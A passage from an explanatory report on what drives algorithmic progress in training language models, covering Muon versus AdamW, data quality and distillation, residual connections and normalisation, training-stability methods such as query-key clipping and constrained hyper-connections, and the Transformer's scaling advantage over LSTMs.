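An optimiser's effectiveness also depends on the model architecture. Adam, the basis for AdamW, trains Transformers more efficiently than plain gradient descent, but most of the best LSTMs used plain gradient descent or RMSProp.

### Muon, a new optimiser

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the most prominent recent challenger to AdamW. Both start from the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the loss. AdamW changes a parameter w by

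−η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's gradient and v is a running average of the gradient's square. Dividing by √v gives parameters with large and small gradients steps of similar size. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and the last term, called weight decay, pulls the parameter slightly towards zero. AdamW treats every parameter separately.

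Muon works on a whole layer at once. A layer's parameters form a grid of numbers, or matrix, and so does their averaged gradient. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In practice, a few directions can dominate the gradient. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the layer also learns along the weaker directions.

Calculating the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and applies a simple formula to it five times. The formula changes each strength s to

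3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

If a gradient has strengths of 0.995 and 0.1 in two directions, five rounds change them to about 0.70 and 0.71, almost eliminating the tenfold difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that AdamW still updates the parameters that turn tokens into numbers at the input and numbers into predictions at the output.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), at the company Moonshot AI, made the strongest claim for the Muon optimiser at scale in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They found that the original version lost its advantage in larger models with more data because some weights grew too large. They added weight decay and rescaled the updates so that Muon could use AdamW's learning rate. Muon then needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute in models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Muon* (2025), which combines the optimiser with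 other efficiency techniques, reports 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's compute, improving slightly as models grow. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a much smaller saving of 10 to 15 per cent in tokens.

Liu and colleagues also used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, and compared it with a version trained with AdamW after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored 37.2 against 29.3 on a programming test and 19.8 against 16.1 on a mathematics test. The two scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge, and the AdamW version scored higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

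### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

A new optimiser can look good because its developers compared it with a badly tuned AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe could make AdamW twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. They then tuned each of eleven optimisers separately and compared them. For each model size, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data and used it to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss.

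Muon's advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. The larger Muon models did no better than AdamW's on ten tests, averaging 66.98 against 67.15. A fit to the results predicted that AdamW would be slightly ahead at 7 billion parameters. Muon was the best optimiser at up to about 80 tokens per parameter, but two other optimisers that work on whole matrices overtook it with more data.

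Wen and colleagues warn against comparing models partway through training, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls. Moonshot AI's 1.2-trillion-token comparison was made partway through training. Moonshot's scaling curves are also weak evidence that Muon's advantage shrinks as compute grows, since AdamW's loss fell slightly faster with compute than Muon's, with exponents of 0.054 and 0.052. Taken at face value, these exponents imply that a thousandfold increase in compute would reduce a 1.9-fold compute saving to about 1.5-fold. But a change of 0.002 in either exponent could remove the decline.

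The fall that Wen and colleagues measured may itself be due to tuning. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model and used rules to adjust the settings for larger ones. They scaled the learning rate according to a theory of how wide networks learn, and made weight decay inversely proportional to the network's width. Muon's advantage then stayed at around 1.4-fold in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It quickly disappeared when they left the settings unchanged. Scaling both settings by a rule that suits AdamW reduced it to less than 1.1-fold in the largest model.

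Small errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent difference in compute. Wen and colleagues chose the settings for their largest models by extrapolating from smaller ones, and confirmed with a full search that this worked well for AdamW. If extrapolation worked less well for Muon, the comparison would have understated Muon's advantage.

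*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) supports both sides. With ordinary weight decay, Muon was again about 10 per cent ahead at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called Hyperball, which controls the size of the weight matrices directly, was 20 to 30 per cent ahead, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters it finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the experimenters chose the settings for both runs by hand.

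| Comparison | Parameters (billions) | AdamW's requirement relative to Muon's |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.2 to 1.4 | 1.4 |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, weight decay | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Hyperball | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

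The comparisons by Liu and by Qiu and their colleagues measure savings in compute, and the others measure savings in training data. A saving by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 looks more likely than a factor of 2, and the evidence does not establish that the saving disappears in large models. Several developers have adopted Muon anyway. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the Chinese models GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as others trained with Muon.

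A method that saves tokens or operations may also fail to save time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison on small models, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when compared by training time. Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of that time. Large developers can avoid most of this extra time, and Liu and colleagues report no noticeable slowdown on their cluster.

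Muon's advantage may also disappear after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models.

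### The case that most progress comes from data

If one of the most promising recent changes to the recipe saves well under half the compute, other changes must explain much of the progress since 2019. Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that remains after they account for compute. On one view, much of that improvement comes from better data, and people who call it algorithmic focus on the wrong research.

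The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 models perform far better than Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, although their architecture and training setup are close to Llama 2's. Qwen3's training data are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that people test, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. Llama 2 may still be better at answering questions about obscure old internet forums, but few benchmarks measure that. Laboratories also pay specialists to write problems and example answers, and two companies that supply such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, have each had annual revenues of around $1 billion.

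This comparison does not hold compute fixed, because training on more text also takes more compute. The argument rests mainly on experience in the field. The 2026 experiment tested it at small scale by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same amount of compute, and found that newer data contributed much more than newer recipes. The experiment did not include the synthetic and specialist data on which the argument relies most, so the total contribution of data could be larger than 12-fold.

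Evidence from larger compute budgets is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite DataComp-LM, a 2024 comparison of training datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. DataComp-LM claimed a tenfold compute saving for its own filtered dataset, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

### When filtering stops helping

Filtering is most useful when compute is scarce. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, and a short training run can use only the best pages without running out of them. With more capacity, a large model may learn something useful from pages that a filter would discard.

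Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of web text and a filter that keeps the best tenth. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses less than 1 per cent of the filtered text. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5.8 trillion tokens, which is almost six passes through the filtered text. Developers often train smaller models on more text, because such models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same budget requires about 18 trillion tokens, which is 18 passes through the filtered text but fewer than two through the original.

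A model learns less each time it repeats the same data, and dozens of passes over a small, clean collection give worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality. A filter that saves compute at 10^19 FLOP can therefore make results worse at 10^25. The best filter becomes less strict as the budget grows, so part of the 12-fold gain from data may disappear at the scale of the largest models. But a collection as small as OpenWebText would be almost useless at that scale, which would increase the advantage of newer data. The experiment's budgets were too small to test either effect.

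### Whether better data and distillation count

A better data filter counts as algorithmic progress under the definition of compute-equivalent gain because, like a better optimiser, it produces a better model from the same compute. It is also software that researchers develop by trying alternatives and testing the results. The difference between filters and optimisers still matters for forecasts, because most of the collections in the experiment are selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Better selection eventually runs out of good pages to find, whereas a better optimiser can work on any text.

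Text that a laboratory commissions from specialists is a separate input. The laboratory pays for every page, and another laboratory cannot repeat the improvement by reading a description of the method. Counting the improvement as algorithmic progress makes that progress appear cheaper and easier to copy than it is.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", is harder to classify. The student trains on text the teacher wrote, or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. It often performs better than it would after the same amount of training on ordinary text, so it needs much less training compute of its own to reach a given level of performance, but part of the computation has moved to the teacher.

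For example, a teacher with 300 billion parameters needs about 6×10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 3 billion parameters on those tokens takes 1.8×10^22 FLOP, about one thirty-third as much. Training the teacher takes additional compute. If one teacher serves many students, or the laboratory would have trained it anyway, the added compute per student may be small and the method may save compute overall. But it usually reduces the compute needed to reproduce abilities that a larger model already has, and someone must first train that model.

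## Residual connections and stable training of large networks

Some improvements save almost no compute in a small network but enable scaling, because they let developers train networks so large that older designs fail. The best-documented example is the residual connection, a shortcut that carries a signal around a few layers. Its inventors trained otherwise identical networks with and without it at several depths.

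### Why deeper networks did worse

By 2015 the leading ImageNet classifiers had 16 to 30 layers, and adding more was an obvious way to use more compute. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that adding layers eventually reduced the accuracy of plain networks, which pass their signal through one layer after another. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20.

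The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so the cause could not be overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. Adding 36 layers that pass their input on unchanged to the trained 20-layer network would give a 56-layer network with exactly the same error, but training did not find this solution or any other as good. He and colleagues called this the degradation problem, and found that training for three times as long did not remove it.

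Their remedy was to build the network from blocks of the form

y = x + F(x)

where x is the signal entering the block, F is two or three ordinary layers and y is the output. If a block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push F towards zero, which should be easier than making several layers reproduce their input exactly. The shortcut adds no parameters and almost no computation, so the comparison with a plain network of the same depth is fair.

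| Layers | Billion operations to classify an image | Top-1 error, plain network | Top-1 error, residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Doubling the compute per image made the plain network slightly worse and the residual network almost three points better. At 18 layers, the residual connections sped up early training but barely changed the final error. A researcher who compared final errors only at that depth would have estimated a compute-equivalent gain close to 1.

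With a three-layer block that needed less compute, the error fell to 22.85 per cent at 50 layers, 21.75 at 101 and 21.43 at 152. The gains shrank with depth, and going from 101 to 152 layers took about 50 per cent more compute but cut the error by only a third of a percentage point. The 152-layer network still used less compute per image than VGG networks with 16 or 19 layers, and it had a top-5 error of 4.49 per cent. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent.

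The plain networks got worse only as they got deeper. PReLU-net, an earlier network without shortcuts, had reached an error of 24.27 per cent, lower than that of the 34-layer residual network in the table. Residual connections therefore made extra depth useful, but networks could reach that accuracy without them.

Residual connections made much deeper networks trainable, but they did not remove every limit on depth. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer plain network had an error above 60 per cent, while the residual version reached 6.43 per cent. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a residual network with 1,202 layers. Its error was below 0.1 per cent on the training images but 7.93 per cent on new images, worse than the 110-layer residual network's. They attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images.

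### How a shortcut helps gradients pass

Training adjusts an early layer using a gradient, which measures how a small change there would affect the final output. The gradient is computed backwards, layer by layer. If each layer is simplified to one number in and one number out, the effect of a change in an early layer of a plain network is multiplied by the slope of every later layer. With slopes of 0.9, about 3 per cent of the gradient remains after 34 layers, and about one ten-millionth after 152. With slopes above 1, the gradient can explode instead.

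In a residual network, the signal at a deep layer L is the signal at an earlier layer l plus everything that the blocks between them added:

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1})

The slope of x_L with respect to x_l is therefore 1 plus the slope of the sum. Because of the 1, part of the gradient at x_L reaches x_l unchanged, however many blocks lie between them. In the 2015 design, a function that sets negative numbers to zero followed each addition and partly blocked this path. Kaiming He and colleagues removed that function from the path in a 2016 paper.

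Vanishing gradients, however, were probably not the main cause of the degradation problem, because Kaiming He and colleagues found gradients of a healthy size in their plain networks. They suggested that deep plain networks might learn extremely slowly, but did not explain why. Layers in residual networks generally produced weaker outputs than layers in plain ones, and the outputs were weaker still in deeper residual networks, which fits the idea that blocks do best by making small changes.

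Shortcuts may also reduce degradation without eliminating it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified networks after a fixed amount of training. Increasing depth from 32 to 44 layers made the training error measure 3.54 times worse in plain networks and 1.51 times worse in residual ones.

### Normalisation and careful initialisation

He and colleagues' plain networks had healthy gradients because they used batch normalisation. For each signal x in the network, batch normalisation computes

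γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the signal's mean and variance over the current batch of images, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and training learns γ and β. However large or small the signals become in one layer, the next layer receives them on a controlled scale. Language models use layer normalisation or RMSNorm, which work within a single token's signals and do not depend on the rest of the batch.

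Normalisation and shortcuts solve different problems. The plain networks got worse with depth even though they had normalisation. ShuffleNet has shortcuts, but Hernandez and Brown could not get it to learn without batch normalisation, so on this evidence normalisation seems indispensable.

Careful initialisation, the choice of starting parameters, can sometimes replace normalisation. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues introduced Fixup, an initialisation method that lets very deep residual networks train without normalisation. Fixup shrinks the starting parameters inside each block by an amount that depends on the network's depth, and sets the last layer of each block to zero, so every block initially passes its input on unchanged. In 2021 Brock and colleagues at DeepMind built normaliser-free networks that matched the best batch-normalised image classifiers. They controlled the scale of the parameters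 and limited the size of each gradient relative to the parameters it would change.

A finished design's failure when normalisation is removed therefore exaggerates how much normalisation contributes. A fairer comparison replaces normalisation with the best available substitute. By that standard, normalisation was very valuable in 2015, when no good substitute existed, and less valuable after 2019. Both substitutes kept the residual connections, so they do not show that those connections are replaceable.

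### Loss spikes in language models

When a large language model's training becomes unstable, the result is often a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss. Some models recover within a few steps, while others never do. Developers often return to a saved copy from before the spike and continue with a lower learning rate or different text, which wastes compute and time.

One way to reduce the risk is to move the normalisation. The original Transformer normalised the signal after each addition, and GPT-2 and most later models normalise only the input to F:

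original: x_{l+1} = Norm(x_l + F(x_l))

later: x_{l+1} = x_l + F(Norm(x_l))

In the original version, every block rescales the shortcut, so the clear path from early layers to late ones is lost. The later version restores that path. OLMo 2 normalises the output of F instead, which also leaves the shortcut unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues measured only modest compute savings from changes such as RMSNorm, but they add that these changes make training considerably more stable and reliable, which their measure does not capture.

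Other methods control attention, the part of a Transformer that sets how much each token draws on every other. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k. The score between two tokens is q·k/√d, where q comes from one token, k comes from the other, and d is the length of each list. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. A token whose score is 2 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. If its score is 100 higher, it gets about 10^43 times the weight, so the model attends to one token and receives almost no gradient from the others.

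Query-key normalisation rescales the query and key vectors before the model takes their dot product. If each vector has 128 entries with a root mean square of 1, the dot product is at most 128. Standard attention divides this by √128, so no score can exceed √128, or about 11, before any learned rescaling.

Moonshot AI chose another method for Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of Chinese-language notes on the model's technical report, explains that query-key normalisation did not suit K2's memory-saving form of attention, which never computes the full keys when the model is in use. Moonshot instead changes the parameters that produce the queries and keys whenever a score gets too large. Kimi, the company's model team, gives the factor as

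η = min(t / max(q·k), 1)

where t is a threshold and the maximum covers all pairs of tokens in the latest training step. Multiplying the queries by η^α and the keys by η^(1−α) multiplies every score by η. With a threshold of 100, a maximum of 400 and α = 0.5, η is 0.25 and the rule halves both queries and keys.

*论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* reports that attention scores quickly passed 1,000 in a medium-sized trial with Muon and no clipping. In K2, 12.7 per cent of attention heads, the units that compute separate sets of scores, needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps. After that, every head stayed below the threshold of 100, so clipping had no further effect. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

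Moonshot did not publish a full-size run without clipping, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute the method saved or whether training would have failed without it. High scores are not always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found a maximum score of about 4,800 in a finished model with 7 billion parameters. During fine-tuning with Muon or AdamW, that maximum changed by no more than 1 per cent, and clipping was unnecessary.

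### DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a more controlled test in *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Hyper-connections, proposed in 2024, replace the single residual signal with several parallel ones, four in *mHC*, and the network learns how to mix them between layers. The extra signals let a network carry more information from layer to layer with little extra arithmetic, but mixing them means that earlier signals no longer pass through unchanged. The signal at a deep layer now depends on the product of all the mixing matrices before it. If each of 60 matrices amplifies the signal by 14 per cent, the total amplification is about 2,600-fold.

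In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found amplification of up to 3,000-fold. The loss rose unexpectedly at around step 12,000, as the gradients became unstable. To fix this, they allowed only mixing matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Each output is then a weighted average of the inputs, so it cannot be larger than the largest input. The product of two such matrices has the same property, so the guarantee holds at any depth. They enforced the rule approximately, by rescaling rows and columns in turn 20 times. The maximum amplification fell to about 1.6-fold.

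| 27-billion-parameter model | Reasoning (BBH) | Reading (DROP) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connections | 43.8 | 47.0 | 46.7 | 22.0 |
| Hyper-connections | 48.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 26.4 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | 51.0 | 53.9 | 53.8 | 26.0 |

The constrained model's final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, but it took 6.7 per cent longer to train. The unconstrained model also finished training, and beat the ordinary model on all eight tests that the team ran. At this size, then, instability reduced performance somewhat but did not prevent training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that unconstrained hyper-connections often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, which hindered scaling. The company used the constrained version in its V4 models.

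The kind of progress the constraint represents depends on the algorithm it is compared with. It enables scaling relative to unconstrained hyper-connections, but it is closer to a plain performance gain over ordinary residual connections, which were stable throughout. Its advantage in loss shrank slightly as Xie and colleagues increased model size from 3 to 9 and then 27 billion parameters.

### Does model research mainly make compute usable?

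Researchers who tested both old and new recipes on both old and new text in 2026 thought that model research had mainly made it possible to use more compute. They reasoned that as models, texts and clusters grow, gradients explode, memory runs out and training slows down.

Their runs were too small to test this. A direct test would train the 2019 and 2025 recipes with steadily more compute, tune each at every size, and record failed runs and restarts as well as the final loss. If the argument is right, the old recipe should eventually stop improving or become too unreliable to use, while the new one keeps improving. If the two loss curves stay parallel, the new recipe only reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss.

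The comparison by He and colleagues comes close to such a test for image classifiers, and its result supports the argument. The evidence for language models is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly parallel curves for old and new Transformers, but their models had at most 29 million parameters. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent and a batch size above 128, but they cite later work in which the right settings almost closed the gap with Adam, much as Fixup did for normalisation. The reports from Moonshot and DeepSeek show that developers have to remove obstacles to train large models, but they don't show how far a carefully tuned older recipe could have scaled.

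Small ablations would miss such gains even if the gains were large. Removing a safeguard changes little in a network too small to fail without it, as with the 18-layer networks. Small runs are also short. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^17 FLOP in the 2026 experiment lasted about 2,200 steps, far fewer than the 12,000 after which DeepSeek's loss surged. If a recipe had a 1 per cent chance of failing beyond repair in every 1,000 steps, about 90 per cent of 10,000-step runs would succeed, but fewer than 1 per cent of 500,000-step runs would. A researcher who tried the recipe in a few of the shorter runs might see no failures.

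Researchers can deliberately cause some of these failures in small models. Wortsman and colleagues (2023) raised the learning rate of small Transformers until they showed the same growth in attention scores as large ones, and found that query-key normalisation helped in the small models too. An ablation that uses only the best learning rate would not detect this benefit. Comparing a range of learning rates can reveal it with little compute, but does not show how much compute the benefit is equivalent to in a large model.

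### FlashAttention and parallel training

Hardware can limit scaling even when training is stable. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 4 million scores and one of 131,072 tokens about 17 billion. At two bytes each, the 17 billion scores for one head in one layer take up 34 gigabytes, a large part of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 GPU.

FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, avoids storing the full table of attention scores by processing them in small blocks in the chip's fastest memory. For each token, it keeps only the largest score so far and a running total, which it corrects whenever a larger score appears. The result is the same apart from rounding. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using these running maxima to find each head's largest score with almost no extra computation, and using that score to decide when to clip.

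Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP misses these savings. Counting FLOP can also miss slowdowns. Hyper-connections with four signals add little arithmetic, but in their basic form they move about eleven times as much data to and from memory as an ordinary residual connection. Xie and colleagues needed extensive software work to reduce the extra training time to 6.7 per cent.

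Very large models also need software that spreads training over many chips. At two bytes each, K2's trillion parameters would take up 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 25 H100s without counting the other data that training has to store. Developers can split individual layers between chips (tensor parallelism), place different layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism), or give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the text (data parallelism). All three require chips to exchange data, and time spent waiting for it lowers utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves.

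In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes objects to counting all of this software work as algorithmic progress. In his example, a company training at 60 per cent utilisation buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40 per cent because of the new connections between the chips. The company then writes better software that restores it to 60 per cent, and might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. The table applies his percentages to a cluster that doubles in size.

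| | Chips | Utilisation | Equivalent chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Larger cluster, old software | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| Larger cluster, new software | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |

The company can now do twice as much computation as before. Multiplying this twofold increase by a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would give a threefold increase, which counts the software's contribution twice. The company could instead credit the new chips with a 1.33-fold gain and the software with a 1.5-fold gain, which multiply to two. Byrnes prefers to count the whole increase as compute. Either method works if the company uses it consistently, and the software matters in both cases, because without it the larger cluster would lose a third of its output.

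Byrnes makes a similar point about chips that can calculate with less precise numbers. If researchers adapt their training to use these numbers and costs fall by a factor of 1.3, an outsider who compares chips by peak speed has already counted the improvement as better hardware.

He also argues that such gains have a ceiling. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a company at 40 per cent can gain at most a factor of 2.5 on the same chips. He roughly guesses that optimisation might make a hastily written first version 20 times faster, and one that engineers have worked on for months about 3 times faster. But each larger cluster creates new bottlenecks, so the software work can continue indefinitely while measured utilisation stays flat.

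Estimates of compute growth already include some of the results of work on stable training. Hernandez and Brown observe that the number of chips a researcher can use at once depends partly on money and partly on how many chips can work productively on the same problem, which they describe as a scientific question. The 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 depended on both, but Hernandez and Brown's estimate of effective compute attributes all of that growth to compute.

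## From recurrent networks to the Transformer

Residual connections kept performance from falling as networks got deeper. The Transformer, which replaced recurrent networks in language models after 2017, made performance improve faster with added compute. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, the loss fell faster with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs. If that difference holds at larger scales, the Transformer's advantage grows as compute increases.

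### How an LSTM carries information forward

A recurrent network processes a text in order, one token at a time, and carries what it has kept from earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, became the standard version. Its state consists of a memory c and an output h, which it updates at each token t:

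c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·g_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

Here g_t is new content, which the network computes from the current token and the previous output h_{t−1}. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same two inputs. They set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much of the result to pass on.

Adding new content to the old memory works much like a residual connection, but along the text instead of through the layers. If f stays close to 1, old content survives for a while. With f at 0.99, about 37 per cent remains after 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The state also has a fixed size, so an LSTM of width 384 has to summarise all the text so far in 768 numbers, whether that text is a sentence or a chapter.

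### What attention changes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a translation system without any recurrence. Their Transformer keeps a separate record of every token. Besides the query and key that set the attention weights, each token has a value, which holds the information that it passes on. The output for a token is the weighted average of the values:

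Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the dimension of each key. A language model must predict each token using only the tokens before it, so it gives later tokens a weight of zero.

During training, the whole text is already known, so a Transformer can compute its predictions for every position at once. An LSTM has to process positions in order because each step needs the previous step's output. When generating new text, a Transformer also has to produce one token at a time.

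Vaswani and colleagues compared how the two kinds of layer scale with the number of tokens n and the width d:

| | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in operations | n²·d | n·d² |
| Steps that must run in sequence | constant | n |
| Longest path between two tokens | constant | n |

An attention layer can use information from a token 500 places back in one step, while a recurrent layer has to carry it through 500 updates. The gradient has to pass back through the same updates, which makes distant connections harder to learn. The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the text's length, but attention still needs fewer operations than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, as was usual for single sentences in 2017.

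### Better operations and busier chips

The Transformer reaches a lower loss than recurrent networks do with the same number of operations, and it lets many chips work on those operations at once. These two advantages are easy to confuse, but a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP captures only the first.

The number of chips that can usefully share a run depends on the batch, the text that a model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that larger batches stop paying off beyond a critical size, about 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest models they could train. In their formula, reaching a given loss with a batch of B tokens takes

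C = C_min·(1 + B/B_crit)

where C_min is the compute needed with very small batches. Training at the critical size takes twice the minimum compute, and training at ten times that size takes 11 times the minimum.

Suppose the critical batch size is a million tokens and each sequence has 1,024. The batch then holds about 1,000 sequences. An LSTM layer can process only one token from each sequence at a time, so a cluster of 1,000 chips has about one token per chip at each step. A Transformer layer can process all million tokens together, or 1,000 per chip. The LSTM's developer could fill the chips with a larger batch, but most of the extra operations would be wasted. Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size for Transformers. It may differ for LSTMs, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to remove the problem.

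Even an LSTM that used each operation as well as a Transformer would therefore be impractical to train with 10^23 FLOP.

### The early evidence

The first large measured gain came from machine translation. In 2014 a system called seq2seq used one LSTM to compress a sentence into a fixed-size state and another to write the translation from it. Hernandez and Brown estimated its training compute at 4.0×10^19 FLOP. The smaller of the two main Transformers in the 2017 paper used 3.3×10^18 and matched seq2seq on English-French translation about 20 per cent of the way through its training. The saving is

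4.0×10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3×10^18) ≈ 61

in three years, a halving time of six months, compared with 16 months for image classification.

Attention does not account for all of the 61-fold reduction in compute. By 2017, researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for about three years. Google's 2016 GNMT system combined attention with stacks of eight LSTM layers joined by residual connections. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer matched GNMT with 9 times less compute. Because GNMT already used attention, this 9-fold reduction is a better estimate of the gain from dropping recurrence, though the two systems differed in other ways.

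The ninefold saving may also partly reflect fuller use of the chips. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each chip, rather than by counting operations directly. Eight chips running for 12 hours at 9.5 trillion operations per second give their figure of 3.3×10^18 FLOP. If GNMT used its chips less fully than they assumed, their method counted some idle time as compute.

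Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers as language models, using the same text and a context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs matched Transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the start of the context, but did worse on later tokens. This would be expected from a fixed-size state, since there is little to remember near the start. The comparison held parameters fixed rather than compute, and this choice can change the result. For example, they also tested a Transformer that applies the same parameters repeatedly, and it did slightly better than an ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters but slightly worse for equal compute.

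Later estimates of the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a formula to published results and estimated a gain of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper as the source for a gain of 60, which is outside that interval. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. If the gain depends on scale, some of this spread is expected, because a single number averages over models of very different sizes.

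### Measuring the slopes

To test whether the gain grows with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All of them used the same web text dataset and tokenizer, sequences of 128 tokens, and 40 training tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, the largest runs took about 2×10^17 FLOP for the Transformers and 10^17 for the LSTMs.

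The team tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs that used 5 per cent of the training tokens, then fitted a rule that set the rate for every size. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the results and fitted power laws to the best models at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

| Network | Exponent | Constant | Extra compute to halve the reducible loss |
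|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 1,700 times |
| Early-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 31,000 times |

The modern Transformer's 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM applies at a reducible loss of 3.4, and at 2.5 the gain is 29-fold. At the compute that developers typically used in 2017, the extrapolated gain is about 77. Putting the exponents into the formula for two power laws gives

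f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

The early-style Transformer, which has four older components, has an exponent only 0.004 below the modern version's but 0.022 above the LSTM's. Most of the steepening must therefore have come with the original design. Later changes made each layer work somewhat better but did not alter how tokens exchange information or how layers stack. The early-style version is not a full reconstruction of the 2017 Transformer, since it keeps the AdamW optimiser and a more recent method of setting the starting parameters.

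### How far the fits can be trusted

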